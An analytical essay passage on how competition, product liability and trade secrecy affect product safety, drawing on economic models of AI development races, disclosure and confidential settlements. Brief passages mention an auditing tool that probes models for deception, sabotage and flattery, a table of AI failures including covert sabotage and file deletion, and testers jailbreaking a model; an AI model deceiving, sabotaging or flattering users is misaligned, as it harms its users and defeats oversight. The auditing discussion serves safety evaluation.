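Mainstream American airlines have safety records that statisticians can't tell apart, and they almost never advertise them. If customers rewarded safety, some airlines would presumably charge more for an exceptionally safe service. In theory this would also suit their rivals, since airlines that offer different levels of safety compete less fiercely on price. Savage's explanation for the lack of such a premium is that passengers may recognise a notoriously bad airline but cannot rank the others. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one company, and even professionals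 struggle to predict safety from training and maintenance. An airline that boasted about its crash record might also frighten people away from flying. Market discipline in aviation thus punishes the worst companies more than it rewards the best.

### What product liability adds

Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm their products cause. If a firm in the reputation example also had to pay damages of L whenever customers found out it had cut corners, it would stay careful as long as q(π/r + L) ≥ G. When competition has halved π to 5, damages of 10 are enough to restore the incentive to stay careful.

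Economists long thought that neither liability nor the number of competitors should affect how safe products are. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) explain why in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*. Suppose a guard on a robot arm costs 5 and reduces the buyer's expected losses from injury by 8. Under strict liability, which makes the seller pay for injuries however careful it was, adding the guard saves the seller 8 in expected damages. Without any liability, a well-informed buyer will pay 8 more for an arm with the guard. The seller adds the guard in both cases, whether it is a monopolist or has many rivals.

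Competition rewards safe products only if buyers can see how safe they are. If buyers can't, and the seller faces no liability, the seller gains nothing from adding a safety guard and leaves it off. Buyers expect this and pay less, so the seller may also lose, but it can't convincingly promise to be careful. Strict liability solves the problem because the seller pays for injuries whether or not the buyer knew about the guard. Courts can therefore make up for what buyers don't know if injured people can prove what caused their injuries, which secrecy makes harder.

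The standard model assumes that each unit of a product adds the same amount of expected harm. Competition matters again in a more realistic case that Daughety and Reinganum also consider, where harm builds up faster than consumption, with examples from food safety and privacy. When such harms are independent for each product, every firm takes less care as the number of firms grows. A planner who wanted the best outcome for society would also have each firm take less care, because each firm sells less and consumers spread their risk over more products, so the reduction is not necessarily a market failure.

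Competition can also affect safety that comes from research and design. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of airbags, which a carmaker has to pay to develop before it sells any cars that have them. In their model, a monopolist invests more in such safety when its market is larger, because the benefit applies to more units. By the same reasoning, dividing a market may reduce this investment. Suppose a round of safety tests costs 100 and reduces expected harm by 1 for each unit sold, and the company bears that harm through damages or lower prices. A monopolist that sells 150 units will pay for the tests. If a rival enters and total sales rise to 180, each company sells 90 and neither will pay for them. Red-teaming an AI model is also a cost that doesn't depend on the number of units sold. The numerical example leaves out the possibility that a company would test more to win customers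 from its rival.

In *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (2015; journal version 2017), Chen and Hua asked whether competition can partly replace liability. In their model, reputation gives firms a reason to make products safe, while high liability may make customers less careful because they expect compensation for accidents. They found that partial liability can work together with reputation to motivate firms. The best level of liability does not simply rise or fall with the number of competitors, so a court or legislature can't assume that a more competitive market needs less of it.

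Companies can also use contracts to accept or refuse liability. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models a product whose keenest users gain more from it but also have more accidents. If those users still benefit most after counting accidents, the seller disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. It sets its price to attract the least keen buyers, who rarely have accidents and won't pay much to prevent them. If accidents instead leave the keenest users with the smallest net benefit, the seller accepts liability and invests the right amount. Whether a market produces good safety terms by itself therefore depends partly on which customers a seller is trying hardest to keep.

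### A race towards alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also created powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A second model scores the results. Developers can use the scores as a target while they train and correct a model, much as they use scores for coding or mathematics.

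Rinehart reports that Petri's results improved substantially during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but calls xAI "a different story altogether". Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, a company that stops developing models also stops learning how to control them.

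Rinehart does not explain how competition rewards alignment, but reputation is one possible mechanism. Businesses want models that follow instructions. If a coding agent deletes files it was supposed to edit, its user notices at once and can switch to a competitor. A large customer base also helps expose rarer faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 uses and each of 10,000 customers uses the model 1,000 times a year. Each customer has only about a 10% chance of encountering the fault within a year, but about 950 of them will. If they recognise it and tell each other, the developer can't hide it for long.

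The mechanism works much less well for other failures. Its strength depends on whether buyers would notice a failure and whether they bear the harm:

| Failure | Would the buyer notice? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent ignores instructions or deletes files | Usually, and quickly | The buyer |
| A chatbot flatters its user and endorses bad decisions | Often not, and some users enjoy it | The user and people close to them |
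| A model sabotages work only in rare situations | Rarely | The buyer, and possibly many others |
| A model helps someone break into a computer network | Yes, but this buyer wants the help | The network's owner and users |
| A delivery robot hits a pedestrian | After an accident | The pedestrian |

Customers punish the failure in the first row most reliably, while flattery may even attract them. In the last two rows, the victim may never have bought anything from the company and so can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers may leave because they disapprove or fear they will be next, but otherwise only courts or regulators can penalize it.

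Petri tests for several failures that customers would seldom notice, so the improvement in models' scores is some evidence that developers work on more than what customers can see. It does not show that competition caused the improvement, because alignment researchers may have found better methods, which many of them would want to use even without commercial pressure. The contrast with xAI also counts against explaining the improvement by competition alone, since xAI competes in the same market. Once developers train models to do well on a test, higher scores may also partly reflect skill at that test.

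Comparable scores from independent testers could strengthen market discipline by showing buyers differences they would not discover themselves. But people can learn from mistakes only if they notice them and can recover from them. Rinehart calls it an open question whether developers can find and fix faults fast enough to keep up as models become more capable, and accepts that the progress of 2025 may not continue.

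## The view that trade secrecy speeds release and hides hazards

Critics of trade secrecy argue that it harms safety in two ways. Because a secret may not last, its owner has a reason to start selling before rivals catch up, which can shorten testing. While the secret lasts, people outside the company have less chance of finding faults.

### A secret that may not last

Trade secret law does not stop rivals from taking a product apart. Lyndon (1993), in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*, cites a 1968 case in which a federal appeals court held that a company had the right to copy a Chanel perfume because it was unpatented. Rivals may also buy the information innocently or hear it from someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. Two companies can hold the same secret independently, and either may publish it, which ends the protection for both.

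Companies also learn from the people they hire, though American states limit this to different degrees. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a court can stop someone from taking a job that they could not do without using their old employer's secrets. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, describe the leading case, in which a court barred a PepsiCo sports drinks manager from working at Quaker for about five months, although the manager had signed no non-compete. By 2010, courts had accepted the doctrine in seven states and rejected it in nine, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

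An invented example shows how a short-lived secret can discourage testing. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would end its sales soon after release, and the company could find and fix the fault with six months of testing. The company earns a profit only until a rival discovers the same secret. If that takes ten years on average, a six-month delay costs about 5% of the expected profit, so testing is worthwhile. If it takes two years on average, the delay costs about 22%, so the company does better by releasing at once.

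The example also shows that the pressure to release quickly comes from how easily secrets are lost. A law that made them last longer would give their owners more time to test. Reverse engineering is a different threat, because rivals can't take a product apart until it is on sale. Delaying release therefore doesn't reduce the time they will need to copy it, though the company will want to win customers quickly once the product is out.

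Surveys of managers show that companies rely heavily on both secrecy and speed. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the share of their innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. For new products, secrecy and lead time (being ahead of rivals) each scored just over 50%, and patents came last among the main methods. Lead time ranked first in computers, cars and aerospace, while secrecy ranked first in semiconductors, machine tools and electrical equipment. Of the managers who explained why they had not patented a recent invention, 24% said their main reason was the amount of information a patent would disclose.

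Secrecy had become much more important since 1983, when Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) carried out a similar survey. Cohen and colleagues compared the answers of large firms in 33 industries. Secrecy ranked first or second as a way to protect new products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them by 1994.

Companies in more recent surveys also rank trade secrets ahead of patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023) found in *Innovation and Appropriability* that information technology companies rate every form of protection more highly than most other companies do.

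However, these surveys do not show that secrecy makes companies hurry. Cohen and colleagues found that companies tended to combine lead time with strong sales and manufacturing, while secrecy was usually a separate strategy. A company may value both secrecy and lead time without one causing the other. *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance*, which comes closer to a causal test, found that when state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, new firms' sales growth rose by 2% relative to other firms, and companies developed more new products. But the additional products could have resulted from shorter testing or more investment.

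### What secrecy keeps outsiders from learning

On this view, secrecy can hide hazards even when a product's release is not rushed. Lyndon points out that information about a product's effects may be worth money if few people have it, but it may also be what doctors and researchers need to identify a disease. A company that keeps the information secret to protect its commercial value also keeps it from them.

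Secrecy prevents buyers from comparing products. They are less likely to find out that a company has cut corners, so the company has less reason to fear for its reputation. Secrecy also stops rivals from learning from each other's failures. Suppose five robot makers use the same type of sensor, which has a hidden fault, and each has a 20% chance of discovering it in any year. A company that relies on its own experience will take five years on average to find the fault. If all five share what they find, there is a 67% chance that they will all know about it within a year. Yet the first company to discover it may prefer to fix its own robots quietly and let its competitors' robots fail.

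Regulators may know about a hazard and still hesitate to warn anyone. Morten's *Free the Information* describes the dilemma of an agency that holds safety information containing a commercially valuable secret. Keeping the information secret could leave the public in danger, but publishing it could anger the company, make other companies less willing to cooperate and expose the agency to a lawsuit.

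### Why silence does not give bad products away

In theory, companies should voluntarily reveal how safe their products are. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the reasoning in 1981, and economists call it unravelling.

Suppose ten companies sell products, each with a different safety score from 1 to 10. Each company knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers will pay an amount equal to the score they expect. If every company keeps quiet, buyers expect the average, 5.5. The companies that score 6 or more can get a higher price by revealing their scores, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent companies score between 1 and 5, and expect an average of 3. The companies that score 4 and 5 then reveal their scores too, which lowers the average among the rest to 2, and so on. Eventually only the company that scores 1 has nothing to gain by revealing its score,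 and buyers can infer that score from its silence.

The process stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose that proving a score costs a company 2, perhaps because the evidence would also teach competitors how the product works. Companies 8, 9 and 10 still gain by disclosing, followed by 7 and then 6. At that point buyers expect the silent companies to average 3. Company 5 would also end up with 3 after paying to disclose, so it has no reason to do so. Half the companies stay silent, and buyers cannot tell which of their products are mediocre and which are dangerous.

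Unravelling fails completely if buyers can't check companies' claims. Every company would claim a 10, so buyers would ignore the claims and pay everyone 5.5. It can also fail when buyers don't know whether a company has tested its product. A silent company might be hiding a bad result or might not have one, and a company that expects a bad result can gain by not testing. Safety tests of AI models can have all three problems, because the details can help competitors, outsiders often can't repeat the tests, and developers don't have to say which tests they chose not to run.

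### Confidential settlements

Lawsuits could reveal what companies don't disclose, but many end in agreements that forbid the injured person to talk about the case. In *Secrecy and Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) modelled how such agreements affect a company's safety decisions. The company in their model has no competitors, so any loss of safety comes from secrecy rather than competition.

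The model runs over two periods:

1. The company pays for a technology without knowing how safe it is, and sells a product made with it.
2. Some customers get hurt and complain. Only the company sees all the complaints, so only the company learns how dangerous the product is.
3. The company settles with those who can prove that the product caused their injury. Fewer people can prove this when settlements are confidential, because they can't share evidence.
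4. The company either keeps the technology or pays to replace it with another whose safety is unknown. It then sells to a second group of customers.

Let h be the chance that the existing technology injures a customer, a the average chance for a new one and c the cost of replacement per customer. Let L be the loss that the company takes into account for each injury. Replacement pays if (h − a)L is greater than c, so the company replaces the technology when

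h > a + c/L

L includes customers' uncompensated losses, because customers who expect to bear a loss pay less for the product. It also includes both sides' settlement costs. Confidentiality reduces the number of successful claims, which lowers settlement costs and therefore L. As a result, the company keeps some technologies that it would otherwise have replaced.

As an illustration, suppose that an injury costs the victim 1,000, and that a successful claim recovers this sum but costs the victim 300 and the company 100 to settle. People can prove their case 60% of the time if settlements are open and 20% of the time if they are confidential. An average technology injures 20 customers in 1,000, and replacing it costs 10 per customer. The company then replaces a technology that injures more than the following number per 1,000:

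| Who can get hurt | Open settlements | Confidential settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| Customers, and one bystander for each customer | 25.3 | 27.7 |

When only customers can get hurt, the effect is small, and Daughety and Reinganum do not regard it as a market failure. The company already accounts for the whole loss through its prices and settlements, and confidentiality mainly saves legal costs. But bystanders have no influence on the price, so the company counts only what it expects to pay them, and confidentiality reduces that amount. If it counted their full losses, it would replace any technology that injured more than about 24 people per 1,000 exposed. The bystander case is the relevant one for delivery robots and self-driving cars.

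Confidentiality also affects sales in the model. New customers in the second period cannot see the record of injuries, so they try to judge safety from the price. A high price could mean that the product is safe, but a company with a dangerous product would also like to charge a high price. Customers therefore buy less often when the price is high, and the safest products lose the most sales.

For this reason, Daughety and Reinganum find that confidentiality lowers the average safety of products sold even if it does not weaken anyone's claim. But their measure adds up the safety of every unit sold, so part of the decline reflects lower sales rather than more dangerous products. Lower sales also expose fewer bystanders to the products, so bystanders may even be better off under confidentiality if it barely affects their claims.

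A company may prefer openness because it reassures customers. In the model, a company would pay an outside auditor to prove that it does not use confidential settlements, if these would save it little in compensation. The market incentive for openness shrinks as confidentiality does more to weaken injured people's claims. The company would then pay less for an audit, and it may prefer secrecy even if the audit is free. Daughety and Reinganum observed in 2005 that few companies, if any, had committed to openness.

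Campaigners cite cases that resemble the model, including General Motors' sealed settlements over fuel tanks. The National Consumers League's *An end to secret settlements could save lives* describes the death of Gus Barber, a boy killed by a shot from a hunting rifle. It says secret settlements had hidden all the earlier incidents, which had injured more than 100 people and killed two dozen. Montana later became the fifth state to restrict such secrecy.

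Opponents think these laws could hurt the people they are meant to help. The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* argues that a proposed federal law would expose private information, slow complex cases and make it harder for some injured people to get a good settlement. A company may pay more for a settlement that includes silence, and part of that money goes to the victim. But future customers and bystanders, who bear the risk if the hazard stays hidden, have no say in the settlement. A ban would also have to cover more than court records. Daughety and Reinganum expect that if judges stopped sealing settlements but still enforced private promises of silence, companies would use those promises instead.

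### The legal case against secret safety data

Legal scholars have long questioned whether safety information should count as a trade secret. In a 1980 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro argued that regulators should change their policies and disclose the health and safety tests that companies submit. Lyndon makes a similar case for disclosing data on chemical pollution. Courts created trade secret law to deal with dishonest competitors, and it never gave companies a general right to hide what people have been exposed to. In Lyndon's view, legislators and agencies simply copied the rules into regulation, where secrecy has different consequences.

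Lyndon also explains why officials tend to accept doubtful secrecy claims. They can't fully judge a secret's value or the risk of releasing it. The possible harm to the company is easy to imagine and impossible to reverse, while the benefit to public health may be uncertain. Lyndon calls this a "Pandora's Box" effect, and suggests that courts are more willing than agencies to order disclosure because they can examine each claim closely.

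In a 2018 *Stanford Law Review* article, Rebecca Wexler extended the criticism to software. Companies sell programs that analyse DNA evidence or predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and some have refused to show defendants how the programs work. Wexler argued that courts should not recognise a special trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A judge can instead order the company to show the software to the defence and forbid the defence from using what it learns outside the case. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argues that the law overprotects AI source code, algorithms and training data, and so blocks access to information that matters for health and safety.

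These arguments are more persuasive for test results and failure records than for source code and training data. A study showing that a chemical causes tumours in rats reveals little about how to manufacture it, and the number of times a robot failed to stop reveals little about its control software. Source code and training data are much harder to separate from a company's commercial advantage.

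### Does stronger trade secret law make products less safe?

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. The closest test is the fracking study by Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, which found little sign that companies were using secrecy to hide toxic chemicals. Its evidence is indirect because the researchers could not identify the secret ingredients and did not measure accidents or illness.

Companies reported at least one toxic chemical in 98.8% of wells, and they listed about six per well on average, whether or not the well also had secret ingredients. If companies had begun to hide toxic ingredients after the 2016 Act, the number they reported should have fallen most in states where the Act made the biggest difference, but it did not. Lawsuits over toxic harm did not increase in those states either. However, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite wanted to study real trade secrets, so they left out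 the states that let companies claim secrecy without justifying it, where concealment would be easiest.

Stronger protection can even make companies more open about some things. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that companies forecast earnings more often and further ahead after courts in their state adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. One possible reason is that companies risk less by telling investors more when competitors are less able to hire away the people who know their secrets. However, the finding covers earnings forecasts rather than safety data, and companies have less reason to volunteer bad news about their products.

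## The view that secrecy protects investment and can slow a race

Defenders of secrecy can accept that it keeps useful information from outsiders and still argue that its benefits are larger. They say it helps pay for research, may stop rivals from racing so hard, and keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. They also argue that companies look harder for faults when they don't have to publish everything they find.

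### Earning back the cost of research

Research is expensive but often cheap to copy. Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues (2015), in *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions*, describe a case in which an Ohio court barred a former Procter & Gamble manager from a rival's haircare business for three years. Procter & Gamble's managers had testified that the rival could use the former manager's knowledge to copy planned products without doing its own research or testing.

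The argument applies to safety research too. Suppose a company could develop a better way for robots to detect people at a cost of 50. The method would earn the company 80 if no rival had it, but only 20 if every rival copied it at once. The company will do the work only if it can protect the result. But if it does so through secrecy, other companies' robots go without the improvement. A patent could protect the investment without hiding the method, and companies would do some safety research anyway because courts or customers demand it.

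American state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine at different times. The doctrine can stop people from taking jobs at rival companies, so researchers can test whether stronger protection of secrets leads to more research by comparing companies in a state that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere. Klasa and colleagues did this for 16 adoptions and three reversals between 1977 and 2011. After a court adopted the doctrine, fewer of the workers likely to know secrets moved to rivals, and local companies gained market share. Banks also cut the margin they charged these companies on loans by 5.7%, which suggests that they too thought the threat from rivals had eased. But the companies did not spend more on research and development.

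Contigiani and colleagues found that individual inventors innovated less, as measured by patents, after their state adopted the doctrine. Part of the fall came from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, so patent counts exaggerate the loss. The researchers think inventors also had less reason to impress other employers once moving to those employers became harder.

The two studies measure slightly different changes. Klasa and colleagues count 21 states whose courts had adopted the doctrine by 2006, three of which had reversed their position, while Contigiani and colleagues count only seven that had accepted it by 2010. Still, neither study supports the claim that stronger secrecy leads to more research.

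A company that worries less about losing its secrets might also feel less need to hurry. Neither study measured release dates or safety testing, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Klasa and colleagues found that companies faced a weaker threat from rivals but also raised their debt ratios by about 5.6%, so they may have used the relief to take more financial risk. The rise in new products after the doctrine's adoption, described earlier, doesn't suggest a slower pace either.

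### How knowing about rivals can make a race worse

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, what the teams know about each other affects how much safety they give up. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is how much it minds losing. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

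s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

The leader can choose a safety level of up to s = Δ/e, capped at 1, without inviting a challenge. If e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can choose a safety level of 0.9. A leader that is ahead by only 0.1 cuts safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, so a disaster is most likely when every team is weak. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

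| Conditions | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry, and capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivalry, and capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Keeping capabilities secret from rivals therefore makes the race safer under the first set of conditions and more dangerous under the second. The race is always safest when teams do not know even their own capabilities, but a company can hardly avoid learning how well its own models work.

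Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let luck affect who wins, in a model of two states competing to build a powerful military technology. A number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small lead matters. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20.

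Public information is then more dangerous than private information only if m is high. In the paper's main example, the switch comes at m = 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. As luck becomes more important, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chances of winning, so even close rivals take more care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter more when a technology builds on an existing one, because progress is then more predictable. This reasoning may apply better to companies scaling up a familiar kind of AI model than to companies searching for a new method.

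South Africa built its first nuclear weapon secretly in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite publicly in 1957. The United States sped up its own programme in response and launched a satellite four months later.

But secrecy also made the missile race worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. They also involve governments, which may care much more than companies do about losing a race.

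### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

Teams in these models choose their safety levels once, so none can punish a rival for going too fast, whereas companies that compete for years can. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the companies' top speed. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by advancing only as fast as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Each company may keep pacing because it expects its rival to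 start racing if it speeds up.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If companies hide new models for a period L before releasing them, one company can race for that long before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed (g = 1/2), a year of secrecy gives the cheater a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

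How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on the danger. As an invented example, let a company's profit grow by 50% a year when it races and shrink by 45% a year when its rival does, both at continuous rates. Let it discount future profit by 10% a year, let g be one half, and let the risk of disaster be constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these limits:

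| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay before release that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing fails however short the delay |
| 3% | About 3.5 months |
| 5% | About 16 months |
| 10% | About 3 years and 10 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy affects whether companies race only when the risk is intermediate. At low risk, they would rather race even if they could see everything their rivals were doing, and at high risk, each wants to stay within the limits of safety research whatever its rival does. A short delay does not guarantee restraint, since two companies that each expect the other to race may both race.

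The result matters because pacing is now a practical proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon said they supported it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models.

Greater openness can also cause a race, as Fudenberg and Koh show with a model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In the model, a company that stops development can't restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and each company suspects that the other may never be willing to stop. If news travels slowly, two companies may be willing to stop at the same time, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each would rather let the other stop first,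 and both end up racing. With much faster news, a company can be willing to stop first because it expects a willing rival to follow.

In one example, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and discounts future profit by 10% a year. Both companies always race if news takes about 7 to 28 months to arrive on average. They may stop together if the delay is somewhat longer, and a company gains by stopping first if it is shorter. A modest increase in openness could therefore do harm, even though a large increase would help. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the paper that any slowdown would require companies to share information transparently.

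Publishing research has a different effect from revealing a company's progress. Gan found that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, labs would slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. No lab could get ahead of the others, and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created. But Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can use them too.

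### Theft and misuse

Secrecy can also keep discoveries from people who would use them to do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that American physicists began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb began to seem achievable. More recently, publishing the gene sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens raised fears that terrorists might use them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that biological research could continue, though more slowly, even if a government banned most publication.

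An AI developer has similar reasons to keep some information secret. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Published training methods help any group with enough computing power, including a careless one. Test results can also be dangerous. If testers trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, a full account of the test would contain both the trick and the instructions.

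The security argument for secrecy is strong for details such as the prompts testers used to get past safeguards, but much weaker for the overall result. A developer can report that testers succeeded in 12 out of 100 attempts without publishing those prompts. The figure might encourage some attackers to try, but customers and regulators could also use it to judge how far to trust the safeguards.

Keeping a fault secret becomes harder to defend the longer it goes unfixed. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering an unpublished fault. Secrecy makes sense if the company fixes the fault within a month, but after two years the chance that attackers have found it rises to 71%, and users will have had no warning. Researchers who find faults in ordinary software therefore often tell the maker first, then publish after a repair or a deadline, commonly 90 days. AI developers may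 also need to warn each other privately, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

A company that must publish whatever it learns about its product's risks may prefer not to investigate them. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 2012 article, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In a simple example of the problem, a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, testing it costs 10, and the company pays nothing for injuries. Buyers would pay 100 for a product they knew was safe and 40 for one they knew was risky, so they pay 70 for an untested one.

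If the law makes companies publish every result, a test is equally likely to raise the price to 100 or lower it to 40. The average price is still 70, so a company that doesn't test saves the 10 a test would cost.

If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish a good test result and stay silent about a bad one. While buyers assume that silent companies haven't tested, a good result brings in 100 and a bad one 70. The average is 85, or 75 after paying for the test, which is more than the 70 a company would get without testing. Once buyers realise that companies are testing, they take silence as a bad sign and pay silent companies only 40. A company that tests can then expect 70, or 60 after paying for the test, while one that doesn't test gets 40. Every company therefore keeps testing, and buyers learn which products are safe even though no law requires disclosure.

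Polinsky and Shavell conclude that companies learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, but that mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of what companies already know, so either rule may be better for society. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference because a company gains nothing by hiding a risk.

Governments can also require the testing itself, as they do for new medicines. A company then can't avoid bad news by skipping the required tests, though it may still choose how much further testing to do.

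The argument also depends on buyers caring about the risk. When most of the victims would be bystanders, buyers may pay about the same whatever the tests show, so the right to withhold results gives the company no reason to test. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least likely to encourage testing for the harms that markets already neglect.

### Which secrets the arguments cover

Secrecy about capabilities and methods has a different justification from secrecy about hazards, because accident counts are of little use to a rival. The arguments apply as follows:

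| Information | Protecting investment | Slowing a race | Preventing misuse | Encouraging tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, code and model weights | Strong case | Depends on whether everyone shares | Strong case | Does not apply |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Some case | Could help or hurt | Some case | Does not apply |
| Instructions for exploiting a fault | Weak case | Does not apply | Strong case until the company fixes it | Weak case |
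| Failure rates and accident records | Weak case | Does not apply | Weak case | Some case if testing is voluntary and buyers bear the risk |

Only the argument about testing gives much support to hiding failure rates and accident records, and it supports letting companies stay silent, not letting them mislead people who ask.

The categories are easier to separate for robots than for advanced AI, where a capability can itself be the hazard. If a developer publishes a test showing that its model can break into well-defended computer networks, the public learns of a danger, but rivals also learn how good the model is and thieves gain a reason to steal it. The developer could instead announce that the model had crossed a danger threshold and withhold the exact score and the methods of attack. Rivals would still learn something about its progress, which might make them hurry or help them trust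 an agreement to slow down.

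## What experiments and industry statistics show

The models described so far show what companies would do under stated assumptions. Researchers have also studied how people and companies actually behave, using experiments with volunteers and data from industries where the amount of competition varies. Most of this work tests whether competition reduces safety effort and provides little evidence about secrecy. None of the industry studies covers AI developers or robot makers, so their relevance here depends on how closely the industries studied resemble AI and robotics.

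### Competition and moral behaviour

Early experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse had conflicting results. In a well-known one, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market, but follow-up studies with other designs left the finding in doubt. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams around the world to design their own tests. They chose 50 of the 95 designs at random and received working software for 45. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people, recruited online, to those 45 experiments, with about 400 in each. Roughly half the participants in each experiment competed.

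In one experiment, researchers measured how much people exaggerated their scores on a five-minute puzzle task that paid £0.10 for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competition group earned another £0.70 if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen rival. In another experiment, people did a dull task, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 people in the competition group. Participants then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity.

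Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.085 (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). This is measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, someone from the competition group would behave worse than someone from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

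The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Eight designs gave some statistical evidence of harm, two gave evidence of a benefit, and the other 35 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. On that estimate, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs, however many people took part. The result of any single experiment could fall between −0.477 and 0.308, so one striking laboratory finding is weak evidence that competition either harms or improves behaviour.

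Nobody has explained most of this variation. Huber and colleagues compared designs by the kind of behaviour they measured, whether winning brought money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together these features accounted for at most 6.4% of the variation. There was no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly. In four designs, people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and excluding those designs shrinks the average effect to about −0.065.

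The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and nobody could get hurt, so the findings show little about how managers treat a known hazard. They are some evidence against the idea that competition generally corrupts people. But the race models don't depend on that idea, because in them competition changes what a careful company stands to lose, even if the values of the people in charge stay the same.

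### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour in a setting closer to the race models. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

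A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

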